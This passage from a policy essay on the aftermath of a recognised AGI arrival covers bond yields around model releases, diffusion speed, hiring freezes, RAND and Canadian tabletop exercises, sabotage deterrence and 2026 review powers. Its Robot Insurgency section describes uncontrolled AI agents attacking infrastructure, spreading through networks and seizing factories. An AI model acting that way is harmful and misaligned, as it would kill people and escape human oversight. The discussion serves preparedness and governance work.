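The relation above leaves out uncertainty. If growth has a standard deviation *s*, the real rate becomes ρ + γ*g* − ½γ²*s*², because people save more when they might end up poor. With γ = 1, a standard deviation of 40 per cent a year would cancel the 8-point rise. That is enormous, but people who thought prosperity, concentrated power and loss of control equally likely might be almost that uncertain.

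The gains might also go to the wrong people for the theory to work. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), attributes the result to differences between households. If the people who own shares get the gains while those who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer, the second group will save more and accept lower interest. (Taxes on automation or a public wealth fund could change who belongs to it.)

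Growth may also satisfy people less than the formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept the related point that if AI keeps creating new goods people badly want, people may value extra consumption as much as ever and see no reason to save less. Even then, fear of extinction would raise rates.

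### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for evidence of such beliefs in actual prices. It examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, it tracks the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected American government bonds for 30 trading days before and after the release. A bond's yield is the annual return to somebody who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures.

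Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for AGI earlier or later. The declines came mainly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward. With a window of 15 trading days on either side, random dates would produce movements that large less than 1 per cent of the time, even after a correction for testing many bonds. The other 13 releases had no clear effect. A test with weaker assumptions about how the laboratories time their releases gave significant results for the shorter window but not the longer one. Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 index of large American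 companies showed no consistent pattern.

Investors seem to react to news about AI, but in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. In a standard model with γ = 2, the reaction to an average release would mean that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (a catastrophe, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that each better model made investors so much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

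Maresca offers one explanation. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes another, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against an American default, which mostly did not move. Good news about productivity can also lead firms to postpone irreversible investments and so borrow less for now.

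According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves, but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. The difference might reflect who gets the gains, since a freely available model spreads them more widely.

None of the 30 releases in the study was close to a recognised arrival of AGI. Each changed expectations only a little, and a small change could make workers save more, whereas a large one could convince everybody that growth was about to rise sharply. The study is therefore better evidence that markets would react than of the direction they would move.

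### The weeks after Astra

On 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra was released, the S&P 500 rose 1.1 per cent and the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.79 to 4.77 per cent. *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease* (Veiga, 2026) attributes the day's trading to other news. A governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had made remarks that some investors took to mean an interest rate rise was less likely, and Nvidia had announced that it would buy the AI platform Hugging Face for $13 billion.

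The share prices of individual companies moved more. iProUP's *GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI sacudió Wall Street* reports a rise of over 8 per cent in the shares of Oracle, which has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing power. Investors may have expected more demand for data centres, which they could do without believing that AGI had arrived.

The rise in bond yields over the rest of September is not reliable evidence of what investors expected from AGI. The ten-year yield rose by about half a point, to 5.29 per cent, which is roughly what the theory would predict if investors had raised the chance of a decade of 10 per cent growth from 10 to 20 per cent. But the two-year yield, which mostly follows expectations about the Federal Reserve, rose by just as much. The Los Angeles Times article *Stocks fall after the bond market cranks the pressure even higher* (2026) attributes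 the high long-term yields to inflation, a strong economy, government debt and oil prices during the war with Iran. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that inflation-adjusted yields had already reached their highest level in over a decade by mid-August.

Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term US bond yields to AI, and roughly 70 per cent of that fifth to hopes of faster growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. The ten-year yield rose from 4.20 per cent at the start of 2026 to a peak of 5.34 per cent. If ING's shares apply to that whole rise, hopes of AI-driven growth added about 0.16 percentage points. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, thinks even the broader AI explanation is wrong and that data on saving and investment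 point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit.

At another point in 2026, share prices fell on doubts about whether the AI boom could last, and government bond prices rose, so their yields fell, according to HeadTopics' *JPMorgan Analyst Predicts Bond Yields Stuck High Until AI Debt Surge Ends*. The simple theory predicts that yields will fall on bad news about AI, but frightened investors also tend to buy government bonds whatever the cause of their fear.

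In the early 2023 blog post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low long-term interest rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong. The second seems more plausible now than it did then. But a recognised arrival would be difficult for markets in either case, because investors would sharply revise their beliefs within days, when they might otherwise have done so over years.

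### Does diffusion take decades?

If the technology really takes decades to spread, much of this early movement in prices would be premature. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that it does, in roughly these steps:

1. AI affects the economy only when people put it to use.
2. Putting it to use takes a lot of other work. People have to develop products, train staff, reorganise firms, and settle new laws and norms.
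3. This work took decades for electricity, computing and the internet.
4. It goes at the speed of people and societies, so better AI does not make it much faster.
5. Meanwhile workers are a "moving target". As AI makes some tasks cheap, they move to tasks that it has not yet automated.

AGI would therefore bring no sudden economic shock.

The first step is true of productivity, but not of bond prices or hiring plans, which respond to expectations. The second and third have strong support. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth averaged below 3 per cent even during the Industrial Revolution, and that the period was remarkable for how long growth lasted.

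Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. An AI that matches people at most cognitive work could do much of the work of adoption itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. The AI could connect itself to a firm's old software, write the training course and draft the application to the regulator.

AI could speed up its own adoption, but the time saved depends on how long the steps it can't speed up take. Suppose a hospital group needs ten years to adopt a new system: four to build and test software, three to retrain and reorganise staff, and three to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients. If AI cut the first step to a tenth of its length and the second to half, adoption would take 0.4 + 1.5 + 3 = 4.9 years. Even if AI did both instantly, the hospital group would still need three years. Adoption in three to five years would be much faster than adoption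 over decades, but far slower than an AGI arrival that takes weeks or months.

New firms might adopt AI faster because they have no existing staff or software to reorganise. An accounting firm that ran on AI from its first day would only have to win customers, so the speed of adoption would depend on how fast people left their old accountants. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents could simply replace workers without careful testing and redesigned workflows. Their caution is reasonable for buyers of today's products but less convincing for AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, since a system that needed its customers to redesign every job first would not yet outperform people at most paid work.

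The last step also becomes weaker with AGI. A bookkeeper who retrains as a financial analyst is safe only if AI takes a while to learn financial analysis. Workers could still move to physical jobs, or to jobs where customers want a person, but far fewer of those moves would use what an office worker already knows.

### Jobs in 2026

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that published forecasts of AI's effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic. So far the figures look closer to negligible in the United States. WHDH's *Wall Street rises as tech stocks climb* describes the job market in early September 2026 as mostly resilient but showing signs of weakening. Employers cut jobs in July, and the payroll firm ADP reported that private employment slipped in August.

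Those figures do not show how much of the weakness was due to AI. Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would be more direct, but would depend on what employers say. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may quietly stop replacing people who leave.

Call centres are a harder test, because chatbots can already do much of the work. If employment there fell each year by 2 per cent of its present level, the industry would lose half its jobs in 25 years, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. At 20 per cent a year, it would lose them in two and a half years, and the reply would look much stronger. The difference would matter greatly in the Philippines, where call centres and similar firms employ more than a million people.

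The American figures fit slow diffusion. They are weaker evidence against the reply, because it concerns AI that can manage its own adoption and the figures all predate Astra's release. If the reply is right, an early sign would be firms relying on new systems within weeks of buying them, rather than years. The effect might not appear in unemployment figures until later.

### Freezing first

Firms can stop hiring long before an AI can do the job. Suppose an insurer is considering hiring a claims handler. Recruitment and training cost $30,000, and the handler would then bring in $15,000 a year more than their salary. Over five years, the insurer would make a net gain of $45,000. If AI takes over the job after one year, the insurer would lose $15,000.

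The insurer could also wait a year and hire only if AI hasn't taken over by then, which would gain it $30,000 over the remaining four years. If AI has taken over, the insurer will have spent nothing.

| Chance that AI takes over the job within a year | Expected gain from hiring now | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $39,000 | $27,000 |
| 60% | $9,000 | $12,000 |

The insurer hires at 10 per cent but waits at 60 per cent, even though hiring would still be profitable on average. Recognition that AGI had arrived could move a manager from the first row to the second overnight. Unlike the government with its retraining scheme, the insurer has more reason to wait after an arrival, because its investment in a new employee may have become useless.

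The same reasoning applies to offices, machines and software. A bank that expects to need fewer staff would hesitate to build a headquarters for 4,000. Other firms would hurry to invest in AI. By early September 2026, the largest technology companies had already issued nearly $280 billion of debt that year to fund such investment, according to figures from the bank Merrill reported in Financial Express. Total investment could therefore rise or fall, but the money would go to different places, and a builder of office towers could not easily switch to data centres within a month.

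A hiring freeze would hurt school leavers and graduates first, because they have no job to keep. It would be hard to see in the layoff figures. The American labour market already looked somewhat like this in the summer of 2026. In August there were fewer job openings, layoffs and resignations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks slip on Wall Street as rising Treasury yields pressure the market* (2026). But high interest rates and oil prices are enough to make employers cautious, so these figures can't show how much of the slowdown came from expectations about AI.

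Common knowledge could make a freeze worse. If every firm knows that the others have heard the news, each can guess that the others will stop hiring, households worried about their jobs will spend less, and its own sales will fall. This is a second reason to wait, even for firms whose work AI can't do. A restaurant might cancel a new branch because nearby insurers had stopped hiring. Unemployment could then rise for months even though AI had replaced hardly any workers, and most people would probably still blame AI.

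## What governments would do in the first weeks

A government would be less able to wait than an insurer, which can stop hiring and see what happens. Voters will want to know what the government plans to do about their jobs, and its generals will want to know what rival states are doing. No government has yet had to respond to a recognised AGI. The closest substitute for that experience is the tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis.

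### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government, runs these exercises under the name "Day After AGI". Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise for ten to sixteen players, who need no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what it means and recommend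 a response. In a second turn the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and they repeat the process. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A notetaker records what they wanted to know and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

RAND takes this approach because it believes the effects of AGI could be very large but are hard to specify. It therefore expects American policy to develop mostly in response to crises rather than through laws Congress passes beforehand.

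Fifty people took part in the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe. Seven were current or former principals, meaning very senior officials, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had only government people, while in another, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a sudden arrival of AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

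Players first had to judge whether 12 months was realistic for China and whether the American company had done what it said. They couldn't independently verify the company's claim, and they wanted the government to have its own way to track advanced AI at home and abroad.

Players also discussed what was holding American companies back, and many were already looking for ways to speed the industry up while still unsure whether the company had AGI. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

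The players disagreed most about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Some believed in a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power or wealth from reaching a technology before rivals. They were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous, and they favoured an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind, and were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. How much time the players thought they had depended on what each meant by "AGI".

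If the arrival had been clearly recognised, they would not have argued about whether the company was telling the truth. They would still have argued about first-mover advantage, because people who agree that a system is AGI can disagree about what it will do for its owner over the next ten years.

A calculation shows why that is so hard to judge. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If the amount of research that AI can do doubles every year, the leader's AI can do 1.4 times as much as the follower's, but if it doubles every month, it can do 64 times as much. Even a 64-fold lead would disappear if spies stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. It would also matter less if armies and factories took years to put the AI's inventions to use.

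In the first weeks after AGI arrived, officials would know little about the benefits of moving first or the risks, and would have to act on what they believed. RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race therefore uses *perceived* benefits and risks.

### An attack by nobody knows whom

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. The American government doesn't know who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, it learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows why.

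Smith and colleagues report that in every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players thought necessary | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| An AI outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

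A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

Even if no AGI attacked anybody, a government might blame a rival's AGI for a blackout and retaliate before investigators found that a faulty software patch had caused it.

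After the second turn showed who was responsible, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought the two governments should set up a back channel before any such crisis. They also wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

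In the first turn, the two groups that discussed the public concentrated on preventing panic, which decades of disaster research suggest was the wrong worry. In the second, they disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some wanted people to help, perhaps even by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis.

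### When the government has backed the developer

In other exercises, players could see the damage clearly but still disagreed about AI's role in it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus that somebody made with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed biological threats or merely amplified them, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after particular groups. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases and earlier warnings, which would be just as useful against a natural pandemic.

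RAND's European branch and its partners ran table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that the officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled cyberattacks become a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A threshold agreed in advance would have given them a shared signal to act, like the fire alarm that Yudkowsky says AGI lacks.

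In this scenario, criminals were misusing a fictional model, FlowGPT, which the players' government had publicly supported and funded. The officials had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT.

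Several governments now have money or prestige invested in AI companies, which might make it awkward for them to act after AGI arrived. A ministry that had spent years promoting a domestic AI company might readily believe that the company's product was AGI but take longer to accept bad news about it.

Governments could share the work with companies and other organisations. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review, and concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. Much of what it proposes for companies is mundane. A firm could list where it uses AI, make one executive responsible, and decide in advance how a person can override the system. Insurers and large customers could insist on safety standards, while employers and unions could plan for retraining.

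The list may be the most useful of these in the first weeks, because a hospital can't quickly switch off or replace an AI if nobody knows which departments depend on it.

### A country that would be watching

RAND's American players governed a country with several leading AI companies. Most governments would instead be reacting to AGI built in another country. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes a Canadian exercise that took this perspective. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, hosted about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. The participants discussed five scenarios for 2030, three of which involved superintelligence.

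Participants identified no benefits to China alone controlling a superintelligence, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They were less worried about American control, because they regarded the United States as an ally with similar values. When somebody asked what would happen if the alliance changed, some suggested hoping to be on the Americans' good side, and a bystander might be able to do little more than that.

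Even in the scenario where only the United States had superintelligence, participants named nuclear confrontation as the main risk. They thought an adversary might attack before the gap in power became too large. They also thought that for conflict "the perception is the most important thing", so whether rivals believed the system was superintelligent mattered more than whether it was.

A public and convincing test of AGI could prevent a war over a system that didn't exist, but if the system was real, the test could provoke one. Rivals would also be hard to calm afterwards. Participants suggested that the country with the superintelligence might pretend to destroy it and carry on in secret, so rivals would have reason to doubt even a sincere promise to destroy it.

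### How far to trust a role-play

Girven says that the aim of RAND's exercises is preparedness rather than prediction. They are much better suited to preparedness. When experienced officials ask who can test an AI model and nobody in the room knows, they have probably found a real gap, regardless of how realistically the participants play their roles.

The exercises are weaker evidence of what a government would decide. The players have nothing at stake and don't answer to voters, donors or a president. Nobody plays China in RAND's American exercises, so China can't make a move that the scenario's writers hadn't thought of. RAND mostly invited people who already had some connection to AI policy or national security, but a real crisis would also involve officials who had never thought about AGI.

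There were also few runs. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China in the second turn. If only half of all such groups wanted to cooperate, all four in a sample would still want to about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). So most such groups would probably want to cooperate, but it isn't clear whether the majority would be 60 per cent or 95 per cent.

The choice of scenario also matters. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised the risk of losing control of AI, and in the second turn they told players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A real president might never get such a definite briefing. Before their meeting, the Canadian participants received a background paper from a think tank initiative that promotes international governance of AI, and they went on to recommend international cooperation. They may well be right, but their agreement would be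 stronger evidence if sceptics had set the scenarios.

Gruetzemacher (2024) offers some support from a differently designed game, in which players role-played the future of AI. International agreements kept emerging, but players repeatedly had trouble keeping them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of AI dramatically. Players may be more inclined to reach agreements than elected leaders are. But the doubts about whether the agreements would last probably apply to real governments too, because they have more to lose if a rival cheats.

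### Does more awareness bring better policy?

Recognising that AGI has arrived might not improve how governments respond to it. The hopeful argument is that recognition can only help, because a clear arrival would teach governments a great deal about AGI, and governments that understand it better should respond better.

Some politicians had already started preparing for more capable AI by January 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting between experts and policymakers, including members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten security and the economy, even though timelines were uncertain and people disputed the concept of AGI. They expected these risks to emerge as AI systems improved, not at a single milestone. If they are right, a recognised arrival would make governments feel more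 urgency without improving their understanding of the risks as much, and they could respond in very different ways.

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for treating an issue as a threat to survival. Somebody with authority, usually a political leader, says that the issue endangers something people value, such as the nation. If enough of the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow. After the attacks of September 2001, for instance, American leaders used the threat of terrorism to justify surveillance and detention that few people would have accepted a year earlier.

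The exceptional measures a government takes after AGI arrives will probably speed up AI development if its leader names China as the threat, and slow it down if the leader names the AI itself.

This suggests that a little more awareness could be worse than none. A government that has hardly thought about AGI treats AI like any other industry, and may still slow it down because voters worry about jobs, deepfakes or their children, much as public worries held back genetically modified crops in Europe. If the government then learns that AGI might bring military dominance, but doesn't take seriously the possibility of losing control of it, it will want to get AGI before its enemies do. It will subsidise its companies and waive rules that delay them. If it later comes to believe that its own AGI could be as dangerous as its rival's, it has a reason to seek an agreement to slow down. Safety would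 therefore be lowest when governments recognise AGI's military value but not the risk of losing control, and highest when they recognise both.

The RAND exercises are partly consistent with this account. In Two Moonshots, players who feared China more than AI wanted to accelerate AI development, while those who feared AI more wanted to reach an understanding with China. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, when the AI was clearly the enemy, every group wanted China's help.

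If the argument is right, a sudden arrival of AGI could easily leave governments aware of its power but not yet of its danger, because tests of an AI's abilities are poor evidence of its goals. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise learned about the danger because the AI had already attacked them, but a well-behaved AGI would give no such warning.

One of several good objections to the argument is that awareness isn't a single quantity that a government has more or less of. All the players in a run of Two Moonshots received the same briefing but differed in which danger they took more seriously. Governments can also learn things in a different order. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 largely because of worries about extreme risks, without first treating AGI as a weapon it had to acquire. A government that learned about the danger early might never enter the valley.

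The argument also depends on the assumption that a fully informed government would choose restraint. Such a government might have good reasons to race if people can control AGI fairly easily. Even if they can't, it might race because it was sure that its rival would.

Finally, securitisation can fail, because the audience has to accept it. Leaders presented Covid-19 as a deadly threat, but people in parts of the United States rejected exceptional measures, partly because of the economic cost. A president who wanted a race to superintelligence would have to persuade a public that, in the Bryson Gillette survey, mostly didn't want anyone to develop superhuman AI under current conditions. Fear of China might change people's minds, but they would also be worried about losing their jobs.

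### The Baruch Plan

The early atomic age shows that governments can understand a danger well and still fail to agree. After Hiroshima nobody doubted that nuclear weapons existed or that they were terrible. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling them to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

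The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. It also refused to give up its veto.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

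People who make the valley argument see this as governments putting national security ahead of a shared interest in survival. But the governments of 1946 understood the bomb well enough to propose a world authority to control it. Distrust seems a better explanation than ignorance, and more awareness would not have removed that distrust. The Soviet Union already had an urgent bomb project, and Stalin might have rejected any plan that stopped it.

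It is also only one case, and security-minded governments later accepted real limits on their weapons, such as the 1972 treaty in which the two superpowers restricted missile defences. By then they had lived through the Cuban missile crisis and had satellites to check on each other. That history gives some hope for an eventual agreement about AGI, but much less for one in the first weeks.

Rival governments could be keener to stop developing AGI than the United States and the Soviet Union were to stop developing atomic bombs in 1946, because an AI, unlike a bomb, could pursue its own goals, and each government might fear the one it had built. But an agreement could also be harder to reach. Truman controlled America's bombs, whereas a private company might control the first AGI, and a government would have to make the company comply before it could promise anything to a rival.

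### Deterrence by sabotage

If rival states can't agree on restraint, fear of each other might still hold them back. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive attempt at AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and ending, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. No state would make such an attempt, because each would expect this response.

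The idea has some attractions. It doesn't need a treaty or much trust. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and there are many ways to disrupt them because they depend on power lines, cooling and specialised chips. It could also work in the valley, because a government that cared only about its rival's power would still have a reason to hold back.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from seeking dominance only if a rival can find its project, is willing to attack it and can stop it in time. Suppose that each of these has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it. Sabotage then has a 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, chance of working. If the state values dominance at 10 units and would lose 5 if its project were sabotaged, trying is worth 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 5 ≈ 2.3 units, so the threat fails to deter it. If each chance is 95 per cent, sabotage works about 86 per cent of the time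 and trying is worth roughly −2.9 units, so the threat succeeds. A state that values dominance at 100 units would try even then. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a strong belief in first-mover advantage weakens deterrence.

Critics doubt each of these conditions. A state could put its data centres under a mountain or under the sea, or train its system at a site that foreign spies hadn't found. China might not be willing to risk war over a technology whose military value was still uncertain. An improvement in software would also be much harder to notice than a new building.

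A sudden arrival would also make sabotage harder to time. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see. A government must therefore act on an estimate of what the rival is doing, and if the estimate is wrong, it has attacked a country that wasn't trying to dominate anyone. If AGI arrives within weeks, the government might have only days to make that estimate. Once copies of the system are running in many places, destroying one data centre would achieve little.

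Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments consider developing protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", to reduce the risk that one incident leads to war. A participant in the Ottawa exercise pointed out that mutual assured destruction without discussion "is just mutual destruction". Rivals would still need some of the diplomacy that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary, because they would have to tell each other in advance what they would regard as an attempt at dominance and how they would respond.

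In the simplest game between the United States and China in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, both choose sabotage, although both would grow fastest by cooperating. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues instead that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace. Which description is better depends largely on whether states carry out the threat or only need to make it.

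Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose a different way to reduce the pressure. They think the danger comes from the expectation that the first state to achieve AGI will have an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Drawing on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, they recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In the Cold War, missiles on submarines could survive a surprise attack, so neither side had to fire first for fear of losing everything. Similarly, a country confident that it could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to race or attack.

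Deterrence by sabotage works only if data centres stay vulnerable, so it conflicts with a strategy of protecting the AI industry from attack. A country whose AI industry could survive an attack would deprive its rivals of their means of stopping it, and they might see its defences as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### The powers that existed in September 2026

Governments could not negotiate a treaty or pass most laws within weeks, so they would begin with the powers they already had. The release of GPT-6 Astra showed how limited those powers were. OpenAI itself said that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

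Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers could choose to give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its broad release. Constantin reports that the director of the National Security Agency decided which models the order covered, through a classified benchmarking process, and that the order expressly barred its use as authority for compulsory licences or advance approval. The White House did not plan to publish its framework for the reviews, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

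OpenAI took part in the review. Greg Brockman told reporters that the government had not identified anything the company needed to change. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the review a "productive process" and said that closer engagement with governments would matter more as AI advanced. Both men had an interest in presenting the review as a success, and Constantin points out that the order gave the government no power to withhold approval.

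The European Union had stronger powers, but could use them only once a model was on the market. From 2 August 2026 the European Commission could evaluate a model if the developer's documentation was inadequate or if the Commission's scientific panel raised an alert. It could demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. This partly solves the problem European officials had with FlowGPT, when they had to rely on what the developer told them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU was working on a framework for testing models before deployment.

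| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| When officials could examine a model | Up to 30 days before broad release | Once it was on the market |
| What allowed them to | The developer's consent | Inadequate documentation or an alert from the scientific panel |
| Could they require approval before release? | No | No |

These arrangements would have helped the players in Two Moonshots a little. If the company had volunteered its model for review, the players could have asked officials who had already tested it whether the claim was plausible. But the American benchmarks were classified, so other governments could not have checked the answer, and a favourable review could not have created common knowledge that AGI had arrived.

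The company in that scenario also said it had crossed a threshold but did not say it was about to release anything. The European evaluation powers would not cover a developer that kept its best system in-house, and the American review would not start without a planned release. OpenAI was already using an unreleased model stronger than Astra when it announced its proof about the equations of fluid flow.

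If the agencies had found something alarming in Astra, the June order would not have let them stop its release. They could have asked OpenAI to wait, or looked for an emergency power in an older law.

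## Who would be believed

If American officials had asked OpenAI to stop using Astra inside the company, they would have had to take the company's word that it had stopped. After a recognised arrival of AGI, most people would be in a worse position than those officials, because they would depend on somebody's word for nearly everything they knew about the system, including who was using it and whether anything had gone wrong. The earlier calculation about announcements from interested parties concerned whether AGI exists. Once everyone accepted that it does, they would still have to decide whom to believe about everything else to do with the system.

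### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), an influential paper in management research, proposed that people judge another party's trustworthiness by its ability, benevolence and integrity. In Psych Safety's summary, also titled *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, ability is competence in a specific domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust anybody.

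A recognised arrival of AGI would show that the AI was very capable, but it would be poor evidence that the AI was honest or well-intentioned, just as correct change is poor evidence of a cashier's honesty. The same would be true of the company that built the AI and of any government that controlled it.

A laboratory that can train an AGI has shown that it is good at machine learning, but not that it can protect the system from spies or run a benefits office.

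More ability does not by itself make trust more sensible. Suppose a city is considering whether to let an AI run its power grid. If the AI and its developer mean well, the city gains *A* units, where *A* grows with the system's ability. If they don't, it loses 3*A*. With a probability *p* that they mean well, handing over the grid is worth

*pA* − 3(1 − *p*)*A*,

which is positive only if *p* is above 75 per cent. *A* cancels out, so the city needs just as much evidence of good intentions from a brilliant system as from a mediocre one. If the possible harm grows faster than the benefit, it needs more. At a loss of 9*A*, *p* would have to be above 90 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out honest mistakes, which a more able system would make less often.)

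### Trust that fits the evidence

People often rely on things without trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* cites the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf that gives way under a vase. The owner relied on the shelf, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. Another philosopher, Karen Jones, holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, natural or artificial. Jones counts firms and government bodies among the things that can have goodwill.

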